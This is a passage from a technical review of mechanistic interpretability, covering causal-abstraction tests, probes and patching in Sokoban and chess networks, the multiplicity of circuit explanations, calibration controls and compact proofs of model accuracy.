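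Palumbo and colleagues regard both methods as complementary to their own four conditions, but object that both tend to check only outputs. Because neither usually compares the network's intermediate values with the algorithm's, a hypothesis can pass even if it gets a middle step wrong. In the example above, the hypotheses "the state is the vector $(7,5)$" and "the state is the number 5" lead to the same predictions as long as the query never changes. Comparing the state itself with each proposed value could distinguish them.

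They applied their conditions to a small transformer, with two blocks, that they had trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause, where each clause offers two alternatives, such as "$x_0$ is true or $x_1$ is false". Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables. According to their analysis, the first part of the network converts the formula into a list of clauses, and the rest evaluates the possible assignments, of which there are at most 32. They report that this interpretation met the conditions. Specifying a full procedure with intermediate values, as they do, is easier when the network and the problem are this small.

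### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention may put the network into a state that no input would produce. In a transformer with layer normalisation, setting some entries of a vector to zero also changes the scale of the others, which alone may make the answer worse. Lan and colleagues warn that corrupted inputs can have the same effect and produce high scores for components that do not normally matter. Disturbing the network at random by the same amount gives a useful baseline.

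The choice of corrupted input determines which states a patch can detect. Suppose the researcher corrupts dataset A by raising its first target from 2 to 4. Both algorithms now store $(4,3)$ instead of $(2,3)$, but the query $(0,1)$ reads only the second entry, so patching the state doesn't change the prediction even though the network depends on that state. If the researcher instead raises the second target from 3 to 4, the patch changes the prediction to 4 under both algorithms. Only a corruption that makes the inputs overlap, such as replacing A with B, distinguishes the two algorithms. Lan and colleagues recommend repeating a patching experiment with several kinds of prompt.

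An interchange has to compare the patched output with the value predicted by the gradient step, because a rise in the loss doesn't show whether they match. If the correct answer on A is 3 and the predicted value after patching is 5, outputs of 5 and 1 have the same squared error, but only 5 matches the prediction.

For networks that choose among options, the usual measures of an ablation's effect are the changes in probability and in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an option is chosen and the probability that it isn't. Ranking components by one measure can give a different order than ranking them by the other. For example, an ablation that lowers the probability of the correct option from 99 to 90 percent reduces it by 9 percentage points and its log odds by 2.4, while one that lowers it from 50 to 20 percent reduces it by 30 points but its log odds by only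 1.4.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Researchers have also used these methods to study whether networks plan. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. The network is recurrent, so it carries internal states from one step to the next. Each of its three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates these numbers three times before each move.

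Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. A probe that used only one square's 32 activations had 160 parameters, yet it did far better than the same kind of probe on the raw board. Together, its predictions for all squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate during the wait.

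They then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector their probe had learned for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the vector for the required direction to those at the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels of each type and compared the learned vectors with random vectors of similar length.

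| Layer | Agent's route, learned vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, learned vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent's moves depend on the states the probes read. The random vectors, an important comparison, rerouted the agent in about 30 percent of attempts, though the rate varied widely between random probes. With only two routes available, a disturbance on one of them can be enough to send the agent down the other.

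The evidence that the agent runs a particular algorithm is much weaker. Bush and colleagues say its planning strongly resembles parallel bidirectional search, in which several paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet. They base this on inspecting how the decoded plans develop in selected levels, many of which they designed for the purpose. In some examples, a path runs into an obstacle and a longer one replaces it, which they interpret as the agent evaluating its plan. Simple local rules for extending and erasing paths might produce the same pictures.

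Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for such rules in the weights of another network with the same architecture. Each layer has 32 numbers per square, and a channel is one of these numbers taken over the whole board. They didn't need probes, because by inspecting all 96 channels in the three layers they found 59 that represent future paths, most of them specific to a direction. For example, a high value in a "right" channel at a square means that a box there will later move right.

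To check the labels, they erased what these channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. This keeps the activations closer to their normal range than setting them to zero would. The proportion of levels solved dropped by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 random path channels caused a drop of 41.3 percent, so the difference is not due to the number of channels. In a second test, they changed activations to try to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. This worked in 86.3 percent of cases with the box-movement channels and 53.2 percent with the agent-movement channels. The second figure is lower partly because the agent-movement channels have little effect when the agent is pushing a box.

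The weights that connect these channels give an outline of how a plan forms:

- Some weights start short path segments next to boxes, targets and the agent.
- Others extend a segment by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
- Obstacles produce negative values, which stop a segment and can spread back along it, so that another path can replace it.
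- Where segments conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to change the network's abilities. They had trained the agent only on 10 by 10 boards. Multiplying the extension weights by 1.4 kept longer paths stable and let the agent solve a 40 by 40 level. They also found path channels and extension weights in four other training runs.

This account comes much closer to specifying an algorithm than the probes did, because it identifies which weights carry out which operation. It is still partial, as they acknowledge, and 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning. "Bidirectional search" is also an inexact description, because a textbook search for Sokoban would explore arrangements of the whole board, whereas these weights spread activity from square to square. The best-supported claim is that the network builds and revises paths by local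 rules. To show that it runs a named search algorithm, someone would have to write out that algorithm and compare its intermediate plans with the network's after each update.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with an explicit search through possible moves, but they removed the search, so each move came from a single forward pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and one position for each of the 64 squares, which makes it possible to patch one square at a time.

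"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move and keeps the roughly 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker version of it does not. It also uses the weaker network to choose corrupted inputs, selecting small changes to the board that strongly affect Leela's choice of move but hardly affect the weaker network's. Such a change is more likely to involve a later consequence of a move than an obvious feature of the position.

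In what follows, the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's next move. Jenner and colleagues report several effects:

- Patching a corrupted activation into the square where the third move lands, at layer 10, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. This is like a fall from 50 to 13 percent. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55.
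- One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Blocking that single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together.
- Some heads attend along the lines on which a knight, bishop or rook can move. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they blocked what the heads for the relevant piece carried out of the third move's square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles.
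- A probe identified the square where the third move lands with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on an untrained network.

Together these results are strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in difficult tactical positions. The results do not identify the algorithm, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge. They examined a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives, which a search would have to do. Their choice of puzzles also favoured sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles the first two moves land on the same square, compared with 47 percent of the original set, and the effects are weaker in the remaining puzzles.

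Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, confirmed that the mechanism varies with the pattern of moves. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move lands elsewhere. For some other patterns, patching any single head had little effect. Cruz also found effects of the fifth move and weak signs of the seventh. Probes could decode the opponent's moves too, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect. The network may therefore not use this information directly.

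Cruz then tested the network on 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play. Corrupting squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. This could happen if the network compares lines through search, or if it recognises each line separately and plays whichever produces the stronger signal. The test therefore does not establish that the network searches.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move, and found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer's activations gave the winning move but the final output did not. They repeated the three main tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and blocking the single connection in layer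 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Probes reached up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles.

These log odds can make a small change in probability look large. In one puzzle, blocking the connection lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent, a reduction of 1.79 in log odds. A fall from 50 to 14 percent would be as large in log odds, but in this puzzle the network would have played the wrong move with or without the connection.

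Sandmann and colleagues propose that late layers override the winning move because of a learned preference for safe play. They calculated a direction in the activations that makes the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations in that direction after layer 13. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had failed, while random directions of the same length had much less effect. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the best setting solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

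The intervention supports their explanation but does not rule out others. With it, the network also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so there was no earlier solution to recover. Chess puzzles often reward sacrifices and attacks, so a push towards aggressive play could help even if it had no connection to look-ahead.

The failures still matter for claims that the network implements an algorithm. A program that looked ahead and played the winning move could match the network's internal values in most layers, but it would fail the conditions of Palumbo and colleagues at the last step, where it and the network choose different moves.

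## Why several algorithms can pass the same internal tests

Passing an intervention test is evidence for an algorithm only if other algorithms would probably have failed it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checks whether other algorithms do fail, using networks small enough for the possible explanations to be listed and tested.

### Listing the explanations of a small network

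Méloux and colleagues' first network takes two bits, A and B, and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team searched it in the two ways that researchers search larger networks.

In one experiment, researchers ran every possible circuit in a network on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then listed, layer by layer, the logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations. A circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total across the 85 circuits.

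The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it could be running. There are 56 ways to build XOR from up to three levels of AND, OR and NOT gates, and Méloux and colleagues tested two of them. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that both are true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either is true. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and the search found 159 perfect placements for them in the same six hidden neurons.

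These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that hardly matters. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise they added. Only seven distinct yes-or-no variables can vary across four inputs, if a variable and its negation count as one, so a neuron can easily match one of them by chance. Even so, two different algorithms passed a test that should have distinguished them.

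As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments.

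### When the map does the algorithm's work

Most researchers use a version of causal abstraction that maps a layer's activations to new coordinates, some of which represent a variable in the algorithm, such as "A or B". To intervene on that variable, the researcher replaces its coordinates with those from another input, then applies the map in reverse to recover activations. The map must be reversible, but the definition does not require it to be simple.

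*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a further restriction, practically any algorithm for a task passes the internal tests on any network that solves the task. The theorem assumes that different inputs produce different activations, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. It also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

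Swapping coordinates between two inputs usually creates a mixture that matches no activation a real input produces, so an unrestricted map can send that mixture to any activation. Whoever builds the map can calculate what the algorithm would output after the swap and choose an activation that makes the network produce that output. Every intervention then succeeds, but only because the map already contains the algorithm's answers.

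Such a map might exist in theory but be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map by gradient descent until interventions have the predicted effects. In one task, the network was given two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. On a trained network, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested where the network stored the intermediate answers. With nonlinear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex map reached over 80 percent accuracy on this yes-or-no task even when the network had random weights.

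They also used language models with 31 to 410 million weights. The task was indirect object identification, in which a text introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Nonlinear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained models of every size, but a linear map came close to that only in a fully trained model.

The map had low accuracy on test prompts with names that did not occur in its training prompts, which exposed the problem. A map that has learned how the model represents the order of the names should work for any names, so testing on new names is an easy and useful check. It doesn't solve the problem in general, because the maps in the other experiments did generalise to new inputs.

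The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which cannot look up an answer for each input. An algorithm can then fail the test, but the result depends on the assumption that the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this assumption some support by reporting that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causally relevant variable nonlinearly. But it also mentions small recurrent networks that clearly store sequences nonlinearly, and a linear test could reject the correct algorithm in such a network. Some researchers restrict the maps further. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector.

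Even with linear maps, a test can find an algorithm that the network does not run. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) imagines a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject, $-1$ for a man and $+1$ for a woman, and affects nothing. Another direction in the activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose a negative value produces "is", a positive value produces "are", and a singular subject gives $-0.5$. The state is then $(-1,-0.5)$ for "the man next to the counter" and $(1,-0.5)$ for "the woman next to the counter".

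A researcher now tests the false hypothesis that the subject's gender determines the verb's number, using a direction halfway between the two axes. Copying the woman's value along this direction into the man's sentence adds $(1,1)$ to its state, which becomes $(0,0.5)$. The model continues with "are", as the false hypothesis predicts. The intervention connects a direction that carries information about the input to one that affects the output, which the model never does on its own.

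In this example, an ordinary run would reveal the mistake, because the model continues the woman's sentence with "is" when nobody intervenes. But that check can't detect a false algorithm that gives the right answers by the wrong steps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report finding such false features with linear maps in real models, in both a grammatical agreement task and two-digit addition.

### Reasonable analysts who disagree

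Méloux and colleagues fixed the standard of success and counted the explanations that met it. In practice, researchers also choose the standard, along with many other settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these choices matter for companies that might have to explain their systems under the European Union's AI Act. Two competent auditors who examine the same system with the same tool should reach compatible conclusions.

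Mahale searched for the circuit behind indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The analyses varied in seven ways, including the search method, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the measure of success and the cutoff for including a connection. Every setting came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then wrote a short statement of each circuit's size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

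Two randomly chosen analyses led to different descriptions of the circuit 73.2 percent of the time. The most common description, a large circuit mainly in early layers, came from 41.1 percent of the analyses. The next most common, a small circuit mainly in late layers, came from 28.5 percent. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their combined connections.

No single setting explained the disagreement. The measure of success was the most influential choice, but even when all analyses used the same one, the statements differed in 59.4 percent of pairs. Much of the disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the rate fell to 27.1 percent. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38.2 percent of pairs, so the search found something about the model, but not enough to make its conclusions reliable.

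Another objection is that many of these circuits were poor explanations. A third of them had just ten of the model's 32,491 connections. Accuracy rose with size, from 51 to 95 percent, and few researchers would claim that a circuit with 51 percent accuracy explains the behaviour. The largest circuits all led to the same statement, but random circuits of that size did too, so the agreement is no sign of reliability.

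The circuits were also not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of examples, barely more than would be expected from their accuracies alone. Mahale limits the conclusion to one model and one task, and had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model.

### Assumptions behind causal claims

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for evidence to single out one cause. For example, suppose a patch restores the right answer, and a researcher concludes that the network normally uses the patched component. The researcher is assuming that the patch did not activate a different pathway that is usually dormant. Measuring the size of the effect does not test this assumption.

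In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten well-known interpretability papers for such assumptions. None had a section on them, six discussed some of them, and four did not state any. Eight papers treated a good validation score as support for a causal claim, five without stating what else had to be true and three with caveats. The other two distinguished the score from the claim, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

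The audit is suggestive at best. Lin and Liu selected the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. They added a sample of 30 papers with two coders and again found no section dedicated to assumptions, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, where no such section could appear. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The useful finding is that several influential papers did not state their assumptions at all, since a paper can discuss them without a separate heading.

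One recommendation is that a paper list the assumptions behind each causal claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false. For the claim that a transformer runs a gradient step, the list might include the assumptions that the transformer stores the fitted vector linearly and that it has no second route from the examples to the answer.

### Whether a test can return the answer no

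A test's value depends on how often it accepts false hypotheses. Suppose a hypothesis has an even chance of being true and the test accepts 90 percent of true hypotheses. If the test also accepts 60 percent of false ones, passing raises the probability that the hypothesis is true only from 50 to 60 percent. If it accepts 5 percent of false ones, passing raises that probability to about 95 percent. Researchers can rarely calculate these rates for a trained network, because they don't know which algorithm it runs. They can estimate the rates on networks whose algorithms they do know, a process called calibration.

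The easiest control to run is an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights, so it has not learned any algorithm for the task. In experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, this control showed that the nonlinear maps were nearly useless as evidence, because they scored over 80 percent and 100 percent on these untrained networks. A linear probe or map can also do fairly well on an untrained network, because random layers preserve much of the information in the input. The meaningful result is therefore the improvement over the untrained score.

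An untrained network is a weak control because it usually fails at the task, and many tests would reject it for that reason alone. Checking whether a test can reject the wrong algorithm in a network that gets the right answers is harder, and requires a network that solves the task by a known method.

Tracr compiles programs into transformer weights. Researchers write the programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and feed-forward layers. The resulting network runs the program by design, so anyone can check whether a verification method recovers the right steps and whether it also accepts a different program. The hand-built constructions for regression can serve the same purpose.

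Unlike trained weights, compiled weights are usually sparse and tidy, with separate entries for separate variables. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, tries to make the comparison more realistic by training the networks. It assigns an algorithm's variables to parts of a network and makes interchange interventions throughout training, adjusting the weights until the output changes as it would in the algorithm. It also trains the remaining parts to have no effect on the output.

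The main objection is that a planted algorithm may be easier to find than one a network has learned. The InterpBench networks are especially open to this objection because their training uses the same kind of intervention as many of the tests. Training a network to use a particular algorithm may make it unrealistic, but the algorithm in a realistic, ordinarily trained network is unknown. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes a related point about compiled programs, which contain what their author wrote and not necessarily what a trained network does.

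The objection limits what we can conclude from a success, but a failure is still informative. If a method can't find a planted algorithm under favourable conditions, we have little reason to trust it on a language model. If it reports gradient descent in a network built to run least squares, it will probably make the same mistake on other networks.

For regression there is also a partial way around the trade-off. A single layer of linear attention cannot compute least squares, whatever its weights. Researchers can therefore train such a layer in the ordinary way, without planting anything, and test it for least squares, knowing that any positive result is an error.

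### Setting the standard before the analysis

A vague claim can survive almost any result, because its author can always retreat to a weaker version. Fixing a numerical threshold in advance prevents this, but only if the test can fail. McCann set four thresholds for a two-layer transformer with 104,448 weights that tracks nested brackets:

- The average difference between the network's outputs and the algorithm's, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, should be below 0.0001.
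- The mean squared difference between their weights, after allowing for equivalent arrangements, should be below 0.001.
- The predicted and measured effects of patching each component should have a correlation above 0.99.
- The predicted and measured effects of ablating each component should also have a correlation above 0.99.

The network passed the last three tests, but McCann acknowledges that it could hardly have failed them. The algorithm's specification was the trained network with some weights combined and the parts labelled, so the two sets of weights were bound to match. The method for predicting the effects was mathematically equivalent to measuring them, apart from a small numerical error. Only the output comparison was a real test, and the network missed the threshold by a factor of 1.74. When McCann applied the specification to separately trained copies of the network, the correlations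 fell to between 0.52 and 0.69.

Preset standards also make it harder to leave out inconvenient results. Mahale published the analysis plan before the main experiment and wrote two versions of the abstract, one for each possible outcome. One planned test checked whether the discovered circuits could be told apart from random ones by how often their statements disagreed. With all sizes pooled, statements from the discovered circuits disagreed in 73.2 percent of pairs, compared with 67.7 percent for random circuits. Mahale reported this but explained that it was an artefact of the mix of sizes, because among circuits of equal size, statements from the discovered ones disagreed less often.

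Another remedy is to run the same test on specific rival algorithms. Both XOR algorithms get a perfect score, so the score doesn't show which one the network runs. The comparison is fair only if every candidate gets the same kind of map, the same amount of training data and the same number of adjustable parameters. If the candidates still tie, the researcher needs an input or an intervention for which they predict different outputs. Dataset B is such an input for the single gradient step and least squares.

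Uncertainty estimates are most useful when they cover all the main sources of variation. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for every error rate. For one condition, they found no violations among 80,000 test formulas, so the true rate is probably below 0.004 percent. Their intervals account for variation from the choice of formulas, but not from the choice of analysis or training run. Mahale's intervals instead describe how results vary across analyses of a single model. For a claim about what training produces, variation between runs probably matters more, as Hagiwara's ten networks suggest.

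### Checking each step separately

Palumbo and colleagues' axiomatic approach requires a proposed program to match the network's intermediate values as well as its output. Their 2-SAT network shows why both checks are needed. In its second block, 34 neurons respond to different assignments of true and false to the variables, and a strong response from any of them makes the network classify the formula as satisfiable.

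Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of these neurons. Under the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and responds if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can also describe a neuron whose response falls when certain assignments satisfy the formula. The table gives upper bounds on the error rates of both descriptions.

| Description of the neurons | Neuron responses predicted wrongly | Network's answer changes when the description replaces the neurons |
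|---|---|---|
| List of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The list would score better on a test of outputs alone, although it describes the neurons less accurately. An error in one neuron often has no effect on the answer, because another neuron has already responded to the same formula. The left-hand column matters more for understanding how the network works, and an error rate of 18 percent is a substantial gap in the explanation.

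The good results in the right-hand column also depended on how Palumbo and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the program's values. They set each active neuron to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold they had used to count a neuron as active. Without this amplification, the network's answer changed for up to 24.9 percent of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5 percent with the lists. The program therefore records which neurons are active but loses some information about how strongly they respond.

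The outcome can also depend on how a match is defined. For the first block, which is meant to turn the formula into a list of clauses, the error rate was zero when "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or $x_0$" counted as the same clause, but as high as 84.9 percent when the order had to match. Ignoring the order is reasonable here because the order doesn't change a clause's meaning and hardly affects the second block.

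The choice was less obvious for the network trained on modular addition, which adds numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. According to the standard explanation, the network represents each number as angles at five frequencies, adds the angles, and chooses the answer that fits them best. Palumbo and colleagues found no errors in the middle step when they treated internal states with the same effect on the final answer as equal. But when they compared the values rounded to one decimal place, the explanation failed on every input. The first comparison partly tests the output instead of the middle step, so the evidence supports the general strategy better than the exact values that the explanation assigns to the middle of the network.

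Step-by-step checks reduce the number of algorithms that can pass, but more than one may still pass. Palumbo and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary but say they may not always be sufficient. Compact proofs offer another way to compare explanations, by measuring how much each one reduces the computation needed to prove that a network is accurate.

### Whether the explanation has to be unique

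Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation does not have to be unique as long as it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. When critics showed that distributed alignment search can act through pathways the network does not normally use, its supporters similarly replied that the method still produces features people can use to predict and change the output.

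This standard is sensible for many purposes. An engineer who wants to change a model's answer needs an intervention that works reliably, and may not care whether it uses the model's normal pathway. The standard is harder to accept for predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. For example, tests on prompts like dataset A could not show whether the single gradient step or least squares would better predict the model's answers once the inputs overlap.

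The physics comparison is also limited, because the two formulations of mechanics are mathematically equivalent for the systems that both describe, so no experiment on those systems could favour either. But the two XOR algorithms compute different intermediate values, and a researcher can build one network that contains only the first pair of values and another that contains only the second. Which algorithm a given network computes is therefore a factual question, even if an interchange test cannot answer it.

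## Proofs about the weights of a trained network

A network that computes XOR has only four possible inputs, so its accuracy can be checked by trying them all. Most networks have far too many inputs for that. A correct explanation of how a network works should reduce the computation needed to check its accuracy, because it lets one calculation cover many inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this idea to compare explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They prove a lower bound on a trained network's accuracy, and they judge an explanation by how much computation it saves and how close the bound is to the true accuracy. Each proof concerns the weights from one training run, unlike the constructions and the theorems about training.

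### How an explanation enters a proof

The proofs rely on a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The researchers first prove that the verifier never returns a bound above the true accuracy, whatever weights and explanation it receives. A false explanation can therefore make the bound too low to be useful, but the bound is still valid.

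Two verifiers need no explanation of how the network works. One always returns zero, which is a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy. The other runs the network on every input and returns its exact accuracy, but this takes the most computation. A useful verifier returns a bound close to the exact accuracy with much less computation.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses a verifier that first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. The verifier calculates how far the correct answer's score leads the others in that network, then finds an upper limit on how much smaller the lead could be in the trained network. If the lead is 3 and can shrink by at most 2, the trained network must also answer correctly. If the verifier can only prove that the lead shrinks by at most 4, it counts the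 input as a failure, even though the trained network may well answer correctly.

A better explanation can describe the weights more accurately, which brings the idealised network closer to the trained one, so more inputs pass. It can also show that many inputs are equivalent, so the verifier can check one of them and skip the rest. These advantages can conflict, since a simpler explanation is often easier to check but further from the real weights.

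### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no feed-forward network, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers averaged 99.92 percent accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs.

The head finds the largest number by attending more to larger numbers. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens about once in 7,000 inputs.

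The researchers tried 102 proof strategies, which used different amounts of this explanation. The table shows five of them and approximately how many arithmetic operations each requires.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid going through all triples of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
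| As above, with a cheaper calculation for one minor component | 2 million | 63.3% |
| As above, with a cruder limit on that component's error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For the input 9, 40, 22, 15, the verifier checks simpler inputs that keep the largest number, 40, and the last number, 15, and fill the remaining places with only one other value from the input. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original. The proof needs about four million times less computation than checking every possible input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower.

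The third proof also uses the fact that attention depends on the size of a number and hardly at all on which number comes last. It can therefore treat all sufficiently small numbers together by assuming the worst case for them. This reduces the computation further but also lowers the bound considerably.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on how the proof combines worst cases. Suppose one part of a network contributes $y$ to a score and another contributes $-y+z$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10 and $z$ is 0 or 1. Their sum is $z$, which is never below 0. A verifier that finds the worst case of each part separately gets 0 and $-10$, for a lower bound of $-10$. If it first moves the average effect of $y$ from the second part to the first, it gets the correct minimum of 0. Without this step, the third proof in the table guarantees only 34.9 percent.

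Gross and colleagues also found that more accurate explanations led to higher bounds for the same amount of computation. Some of their proofs assume that attention depends on only one direction, which represents the size of the number. The closer a trained network came to satisfying this assumption, the higher its bound tended to be. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, how closely the networks satisfied the assumption explained about 41 percent of the variation in the bound.

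The last two rows of the table concern the direct path from the last number to the output. This path contributes almost nothing to the network's answers, yet a cruder limit on the error in it is enough to remove the guarantee. A bound therefore depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof as well as on the quality of the explanation, so a low bound does not necessarily mean the explanation is poor.

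### Shuffles as matrices

The most informative use of these proofs so far concerns a disagreement about networks that learn group operations. A group is a collection of operations that can be done one after another and can always be undone, such as the ways to rearrange a row of cards. The six ways to rearrange three cards form the group $S_3$, and the 120 ways to rearrange five cards form $S_5$. The network receives two rearrangements, $x$ and $y$, and has to output $xy$, the single rearrangement equivalent to doing $y$ and then $x$.

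A representation assigns a matrix to every shuffle in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches combining the shuffles. For example, put three cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on zero. Every shuffle is then a rotation or a reflection of the triangle, and a $2\times 2$ matrix describes it. If the first corner is at $(1,0)$, the matrix that swaps the other two is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

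Multiplying this matrix by itself gives the identity matrix, just as swapping two cards twice puts them back.

Shuffles also fall into sets called cosets. The shuffles that leave the first card in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. One family of its cosets divides the six shuffles into three pairs, according to where the first card ends up.

### Two accounts of the same networks

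In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda claimed that the networks use representations. As Wu and colleagues describe this account, the network turns $x$ and $y$ into matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each possible answer $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for $xyz^{-1}$, where $z^{-1}$ undoes $z$. In the triangle example, the trace is 2 for the right answer, 0 for answers that differ from it by a reflection, and $-1$ for those that differ by a rotation.

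In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same task and architecture and proposed that the network finds the answer by elimination. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, each neuron is inactive when $xy$ belongs to a particular coset, such as the shuffles that move the first card to second place. When active, it raises the scores of the answers outside that coset. With enough neurons, only the right answer keeps a high score.

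Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the two mechanisms mutually inconsistent and use them as an example of why researchers need criteria for choosing between explanations. Jaburi also co-wrote the paper by Wu and colleagues, which found that the observations behind the two accounts are compatible. Both accounts left out part of the computation. Chughtai and colleagues treated the nonlinear step as a black box. The coset account specifies when a neuron is inactive but not how strongly it responds otherwise, and it omits the output biases, which are large in practice.

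### The structure both accounts missed

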